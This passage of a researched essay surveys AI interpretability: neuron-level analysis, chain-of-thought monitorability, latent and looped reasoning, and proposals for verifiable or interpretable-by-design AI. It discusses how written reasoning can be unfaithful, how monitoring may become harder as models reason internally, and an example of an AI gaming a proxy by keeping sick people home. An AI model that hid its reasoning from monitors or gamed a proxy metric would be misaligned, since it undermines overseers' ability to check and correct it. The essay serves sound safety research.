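The rebuilt numbers were also poor copies. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers substitute them for one layer's original numbers, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. He added that many papers made this hard to see by reporting loss on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. With the exponent of 0.060 that Madsen and colleagues measured for their language models, the first rise is like cutting the compute about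 120-fold and the second about sixfold. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting loss to compute is hard to do well and that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

The original model still works, so nobody has to use the damaged one, but the damage shows that the features leave out much of what the original network learned. There are also many features to read. Anthropic reported in 2026 that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice.

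### The case for single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the view the essay argues against. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

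InceptionV1's last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the network's architecture, and retrained it with improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but 99–100% of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions stood for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which counts against the idea that lack of room forces networks to mix unrelated concepts. In this case, a change that improved learning also improved readability.

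Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights. The audit counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately, because they can have different roles. Roughly 90% of these had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Both the models and the tests have changed since then, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

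Many neurons that look mixed have meanings that branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak responses matter. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on a single score.

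*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested a different Qwen model more systematically. This model sends each word piece through a few specialised parts called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero each time, the loss rose by 2.9%. By the same rough conversion as before, that is like training with almost 40% less compute, which is far less damage than Bushnaq described for autoencoders.

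AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, given only the description, had to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It simulated the neuron's strong responses well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- It wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

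The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random ones, though perhaps not from passages about Utah. The second test is harder, and the descriptions left about a quarter of the repairable damage unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also found that some neurons have more than one role, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

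In November 2026, Anthropic published similar findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. The network multiplies each neuron's current value by that neuron's fixed list of numbers and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. A neuron can therefore respond to unrelated inputs and still have a single effect. In the open model Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and to a question about the author of a Gospel (John). In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

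Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented related concepts. To identify the concepts, they used a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which finds concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues think much more automatic processing lies beneath those concepts, so the count may miss some of what neurons do.

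The neurons already have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that they detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Changing the neurons' values steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### From named neurons to an understood model

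These results suggest that ordinary networks come closer to Lipton's decomposability, in which each part has a meaning, than most researchers believed. They do not make the networks simulatable. A group called inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word piece if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. The necessary share fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number still rose:

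| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per word piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent five seconds on each neuron would need about 50 eight-hour days to read what the largest Gemma 3 model does for a single word piece.

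Naming the parts also doesn't explain how they work together. Engineers at Digital could read all of XCON's 6,200 rules and still not predict what the program would do after an edit. Tigges and colleagues trace how neurons affect one another in particular circuits, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does so with an automated method. Nobody has yet combined such circuits into an account of a whole language model that predicts how it will behave in new situations. The frontier models may also be harder to read than the open ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't check whether the findings hold for models whose architecture is secret, though testingthewaters expects at least some of them to carry over.

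Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into readable parts and explain how the parts interact. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that the team had moved towards work that would benefit safety sooner. One reason was that models increasingly do their thinking without writing it down.

### Why models reason in writing

Language models reason in steps that people can read because they learned from human text, not because anyone set out to make their reasoning readable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that researchers first saw this ability in very large models, which wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and gave more accurate answers when a prompt contained step-by-step examples. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train models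 to do this without such prompts. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023.

Writing out intermediate results helps because a standard network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing a word piece. Once a result is in the text, the network can use it as input and continue from there. The text is then part of the computation, although an opaque network still produces each word piece.

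*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested whether models use the reasoning they write. In the task, four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model has to track a series of swaps. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives the order B, A, C, D. Xin changed a written step to a wrong order, such as A, B, D, C, and let the model continue. If boxes 2 and 3 are swapped next, a model that relies on the text will answer A, D, B, C. A model that has tracked the boxes internally can ignore the error and answer B, C, A, D.

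| Qwen3 model (weights) | Followed the altered step | Correct without writing, 2 swaps | Correct without writing, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 58% | 4% |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The larger models therefore depended almost completely on their written steps when the task was too long to do internally. But they got much better at doing two swaps without writing, so a task that needs written steps in one model may not need them in a larger one.

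Written reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Xin cites several experiments in which something in the prompt changed a model's answer but did not appear in its reasoning. Xin also cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models depended less on their written steps in many tasks. These findings are compatible if those models could do many of the tasks without the steps, because a model that doesn't need its written reasoning can produce text that doesn't affect its answer.

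In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended that developers monitor models' written reasoning for intent to misbehave. They called this opportunity "fragile" and asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

### Pressures on written reasoning

A model that can solve more of a problem internally has less need to write out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper measures prediction by perplexity, which rises and falls with loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely word pieces. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without writing, and some architecture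 changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase models' control over what their written reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

That could happen quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the trend may differ for other text. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

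Developers could also replace the text altogether with lists of the model's internal numbers. Choosing one word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 65,536 bits. A model that passes such lists from one step to the next could in principle keep far more of its intermediate work than one that has to put everything into words.

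Until recently this advantage was theoretical. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* that earlier methods did worse than written reasoning in models with more than a billion weights, and that the gap grew with model size. Their method, LOTUS, runs the same layers several times over a block of internal lists. It matched written reasoning in a model with 3 billion weights and finished the thinking stage 2.5 to 6.9 times faster. But LOTUS needed written reasoning for training. Each list had to predict a word piece from a correct written solution, and the method worked less well when the researchers removed this requirement.

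Reasoning of this kind is harder to follow. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes another looped model that "does not expose its intermediate thoughts". But such reasoning may not be completely opaque. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found meaningful steps in the internal lists of models with up to 8 billion weights, and improved the models' answers by adjusting those lists. This goes further than an ordinary probe, which shows only that information is present.

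Looped networks may already be in wide use. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped network. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated this as a rumour in September and questioned whether looping is related to hidden reasoning at all. A looped network can still write out its steps, but it can do more computation before writing each word.

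Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its final output. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of requests. Someone who hasn't seen its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse a given request. If the reasoning lets them predict the answer with 90% confidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The method made reasoning more informative in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and it also helped with ordinary models. However, reasoning that predicts an answer well can still leave out what caused it.

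### Text against internal vectors

If internal lists of numbers replace written reasoning, a more efficient form will again have replaced a readable one. This would be better evidence for the pessimists than the decline of expert systems. People wrote the rules of expert systems and chose the concepts in Stockfish's old formula, which could explain why those systems lost. Training produces both written and internal reasoning, so human authorship could not explain why text was replaced. Readability itself would be part of the cause, because readable words carry much less information than the numbers behind them.

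Written reasoning hasn't been replaced yet, and its history so far is evidence against the pessimistic argument. Developers adopted it because it made models more capable, and for several years the more readable method was also the better one. LOTUS has matched it only in a small model. If LOTUS stays 2.5 to 6.9 times faster as models grow, the slowdown from keeping the text will stay within that range, and a developer could choose to accept it.

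A developer can refuse to replace text with internal lists, but the effect of pretraining is harder to avoid, because any improvement in prediction may also let the model do more without writing. Every answer could then still include written reasoning while the model depended on it less and less.

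## Proposals for advanced AI that is interpretable by design

Nobody planned for language models to reason in readable text, and they may stop relying on that text without anyone planning it either. Some researchers want to decide in advance which parts of an advanced AI people will be able to read. Five of their proposals, published between 2023 and 2025, each make a different part readable: the rules about what the AI may do, its code, its theories about the world, the links between its components, or a separate store of facts.

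### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't establish that a powerful AI is safe, because testers may miss the inputs that matter. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, they note, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They propose three components instead:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
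2. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin. The verifier must show that the risk from any sequence the AI approves stays below a set limit.

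The AI itself can be an ordinary opaque network. People need to read the specification and, ideally, the world model. They don't have to read the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and they can read that program instead. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable AI, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays it well.

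A proof that an AI is safe in a world model applies to reality only if the model is accurate. Suppose the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. An AI that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest running an AI for a limited time before verifying it again, and switching to a backup system if events contradict the model.

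The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from 2024, was to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Faster progress in ordinary AI led ARIA to change the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a phase of research on specialised AI models because he expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, his successor, writes in the programme's plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for writing and checking proofs. According to ARIA's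 web page *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

The part of the programme that has grown is software security, where specifications are easiest to write. It is much simpler to define what makes software secure than what makes an energy grid safe, let alone a general-purpose AI.

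### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and expect that the powerful AI people actually use will mostly not consist of neural networks. They would still use networks to learn how to do things:

1. A network learns to perform a task.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. An AI turns what the network learned into ordinary code, either by writing the code directly or by extracting the method from the network's weights.
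4. An AI proves that the code meets the specification. Secure hardware refuses to run code that comes without a valid proof.

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. If each symbol in a proof could be one of two, a 40-symbol proof would have about 1.1 trillion candidates. An AI that can split the problem into two halves of 20 symbols has to search only about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon get much better at finding proofs, and it has. In 2023 they cited a program that could prove 82.6% of the theorems in a standard library. By October 2026 OpenAI could produce a computer-checked version of a major new proof within a day.

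Their third step has gone less well. They argue that converting a network into code should not reduce its performance, because networks succeed because of how easily they learn, not how they run. In one sense this is obviously true, since a network is already a program made up of billions of multiplications, but it is hard to find a program simple enough to prove things about. Such programs exist for packing bins, but nobody has found one for language. Even code that a computer can check might be as hard for people to understand as some of FunSearch's programs.

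Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The logic is sound, but even when a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find. An attacker can also act in ways the formal model leaves out, such as tampering with the chip, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering.

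### Scientist AI

The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on Guaranteed Safe AI, wants to build an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. Its world model would generate theories about causes and effects, in mathematics or plain language, and give each a probability. A neural network called the inference machine would use the theories to answer questions.

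They separate the two because a short theory can have consequences that are very hard to calculate. The rules of Go fit on a page, but strong play takes a large network. In another of their examples, estimating how likely rain is to make the grass wet is easy, but working backward from wet grass to rain is harder because the program also has to consider sprinklers, snow and every combination of possible causes. With 20 causes that may or may not be present, there are about a million combinations, and with 100 there are about 10³⁰. No computer can add up that many, so the network learns to approximate the answer.

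People could therefore read the theories but not most of the reasoning that applies them. Bengio and colleagues say that the network's direct answers "will generally remain uninterpretable", much as a physicist can predict how water will flow without being able to describe the mental process. A user could ask for an increasingly detailed justification, but it could leave out what determined the answer, as a language model's written reasoning can.

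Considering many theories also has a safety benefit. Suppose a safety rule has three possible interpretations, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and an action has a 0.1%, 1% and 30% chance of causing harm under them, respectively. A system that used only the most likely interpretation would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Averaging over all three gives 0.07% + 0.2% + 3% = 3.27%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

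Bengio and colleagues expect this design to be much more interpretable than a single large network and to predict at least as well. They reason that small causal mechanisms should generalize better to new situations, and that the world model can generate unlimited training data for the network. But they acknowledge that such systems have generally been less successful when the world model had to be learned. They also say they know of no test of their methods at the scale of frontier AI.

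Some subjects may have no compact theory. The proposal would then let the world model include an opaque predictor as a "last resort". This might be rare in physics, but the opaque predictor could end up making most of the predictions about everyday language and behaviour.

### Cognitive emulation

In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposed building "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people would know in advance, rather than trying to give a general AI the right goals. It gave few technical details because it believed its rivals were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. By August 2026, the company's web page, also titled *Cognitive Emulation*, described training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly as components of larger systems that automate work.

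A person could follow such a system from one component to the next, somewhat as MYCIN's users followed its rules, but the language model inside a component would be as opaque as any other. How much the design helps depends on how much of the reasoning takes place between components, and the 2023 post gives little information about that.

One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* objected that the project was unconnected to other work on AI, so it would matter only if Conjecture became extraordinarily successful. Another replied that the lack of connection was a reason to welcome the project, since nobody knew which approach would work. The first objection applies to any complete replacement for today's AI, because a replacement is useful only if somebody adopts it, whereas people who build ordinary models can use a better verifier.

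### Language models with explicit knowledge

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) propose keeping the language model and connecting it to a system like Cyc. They suggest that Cyc could reject the language model's false statements or generate millions of commonsense statements to train it on. The language model could also draft new rules for Cyc, which would compare them with what it already contains.

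Cyc could also look for explanations of statistical patterns. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many links between mutations and diseases, most of them probably coincidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could connect a mutation to a disease, such as early osteoporosis. A chain often implied another fact about the patient, such as a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the records.

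People can read Cyc's rules and every step of its arguments, but that does not make the arguments reliable. Most of the rules are true only by default, and Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, all hundred steps would be right only about 37% of the time.

Reasoning in readable logic alone was also too slow. Cyc has more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, each of which handles one kind of problem quickly. It also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat switched it off after discovering that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row.

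When Lenat and Marcus wrote, language models were poor at drafting rules. GPT-3 was given a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and its translation into logic wrongly made the date the one who touched the object. Later models can write working rules for whole games, so this part of the idea now looks more practical. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) reports little enthusiasm for Cyc outside the company that owns it, possibly because Cyc is a closed system.

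| Proposal | What people could read | What they could only check | What would stay opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Safe AI | The specification and, ideally, the world model | The safety proof | Possibly the whole AI |
| Provably safe systems | The specification and the proof checker | The proof and probably much of the code | The networks that discover the methods |
| Scientist AI | The theories and explanations | Whether its probabilities match events | The inference machine |
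| Cognitive emulation | The links between components | Each component's results | The language models in the components |
| Language model with Cyc | The rules and each step of an argument | Whether the model's statements agree with the rules | The language model |

Only Tegmark and Omohundro would remove neural networks from most of the finished system, replacing them with code that people may not understand.

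### The difficulty of defining harm

Proofs of safety require a precise definition of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers could use a measurable substitute, such as hospital admissions, but an AI could reduce admissions by persuading sick people to stay at home.

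Dalrymple and colleagues reply that almost every approach to AI safety has to define what the AI should do, so the problem is not specific to theirs. They add that AI can help by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them conflict. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they also point to useful tasks with simple specifications, such as making it impossible to log in to a computer without a valid password.

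The reply about simple tasks is convincing, and ARIA's move into cybersecurity is consistent with it. The other replies are weaker. Comparing two specifications can't reveal a harm that both omit, although someone who knows the subject might notice the omission by reading them.

Others doubt that a proof can establish much about the real world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions.

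People are harder to model than physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They accept that there may be a fundamental trade-off between readability and accuracy. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable but can make the AI too cautious to be useful. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did might never be able to leave its parking space.

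### Would the old problems return?

These proposals would make the knowledge acquisition bottleneck less severe. In most of them, AI would write most of the knowledge, and Lenat and Marcus would at least let it write drafts. People would still be responsible for the specification, so some of the bottleneck would remain. Ammann's plan for ARIA includes research on how to draw out requirements when the knowledge is "tacit, partial, or held across multiple parties", which is the same trouble Feigenbaum's engineers had with their specialists.

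Maintenance should be easier than it was for XCON, whose engineers could disable one rule by editing another. ARIA wants to build a database that can refuse changes submitted without a valid proof. If the specification required the program to check the panel before putting a multiplexer into a box, the database would reject an edit that broke this order and identify the requirement it violated. But someone still has to update the specification and the world model when the world changes. Adding staff may not help much, since Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally made Cyc's development less productive.

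The rule explosion would be less of a problem for the knowledge itself. Suppose a theory in Scientist AI has 100 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes. It needs at most 100 × 2³ = 800 probabilities, whereas a table of every combination would have about 10³⁰ entries. Similarly, Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc would have needed about 100 million separate rules to distinguish the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from one another (a moose is not a mouse, for example). Its engineers instead gave it the standard biological classification and one rule that two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

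The combinatorial explosion returns when a program has to reason with this compact knowledge, so all of these proposals depend on shortcuts. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, would use a neural network for the reasoning, which makes its shortcut opaque. Lenat used specialised programs, and the two proof-based proposals rely on AI to search for proofs.

Nobody could follow any of these five systems as a whole, so none of them is simulatable. The theories in Scientist AI and the rules in Cyc could be decomposable, because their parts would have meanings. The two proof-based proposals do not need to be decomposable, because their safety rests on a specification that people can read and a proof that a computer can check.

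### How far behind would a developer fall?

Even a proposal that works may lose to a cheaper rival. Suppose an interpretable model needs k times as much compute as an equally capable opaque one, and that a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. After t years the developer has gᵗ times as much, so it catches up with the opaque model when gᵗ = k:

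delay = ln k / ln g

If g is 4, a k of 2 means a delay of six months and a k of 100 means 3.3 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the hardware compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. Better algorithms add to that, so 4 is probably too low for g.

Progress has also sped up since then. Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before. If loss still depends on effective compute in the same way, ln g has risen about sevenfold and every delay is a seventh as long:

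| Extra compute, k | Delay if g = 4 | Delay if ln g is seven times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 weeks | 1 week |
| 2 | 6 months | 4 weeks |
| 100 | 3.3 years | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 5 years | 8.5 months |

The last column is a rough guide because it relies on less than a year of data about one company's models. A shorter delay also doesn't make the interpretable model more competitive on the day its rival comes out, because the gap in compute is still a factor of k.

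The formula assumes that k stays the same as models grow. If k rises with compute as C^p, the interpretable model's delay grows by p years every year. If k rises tenfold for every thousandfold rise in compute, as in the earlier example, p is 1/3 and the delay grows by four months every year. The formula also fails if new algorithms work only for opaque models, because g is then lower for interpretable ones.

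The bottom two rows of the table correspond to OpenAI's estimate for its sparse models. If Guide Labs' small-scale results hold for larger models, its design belongs near the top.

Guaranteed Safe AI has a different kind of cost, because the AI can be an ordinary network. Dalrymple and colleagues expect most of the expense to come from developing specifications and verification methods, which developers could reuse. If developing them cost 100 units, plus 2 for each new AI, and thorough testing cost 20 units per AI, verification would be cheaper from the sixth AI onward. This assumes that a specification for one AI also suits the next, which is more likely for a password system than for a general assistant.

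### Who would accept the delay?

Lenders in the United States already bear some of the cost of explaining their decisions, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The law binds all lenders, so none gains an advantage by keeping its reasons secret. However, it does not require an interpretable model, and a lender can use an opaque one and explain it after training. Credit data are tabular, so a lender that chooses an interpretable model probably gives up little accuracy.

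A similar law for advanced AI would have to apply much more widely, because developers compete across borders and the cost could be far higher. ARIA dropped its gatekeeper plan partly because it no longer expected developers to keep dangerous models off the open market.

Anthropic has shown that a leading developer will accept a short delay without a law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, but that a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei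 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

In the formula, a six-week delay corresponds to a k of about 1.17 if g is 4, or a k of about 3 at the faster recent pace. A design like Guide Labs' might have a k that low, but OpenAI's sparse models would not. Anthropic did not delay its model to make it interpretable by design, so its decision is only indirect evidence of how long a delay it would accept for that purpose.

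The delay may set Anthropic back less than it appears to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company continues. By contrast, an interpretable design with a high k would slow down every model the company trained.

Amodei thinks safety can bring a competitive benefit. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice after those recruits told them this. He says customers sometimes have the same effect. Such pressure could encourage companies to adopt an interpretable design that puts them a few weeks behind, but it is much less likely to work if the design puts them years behind, since few customers would choose such an outdated model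 unless the law or their own risks required them to understand it.
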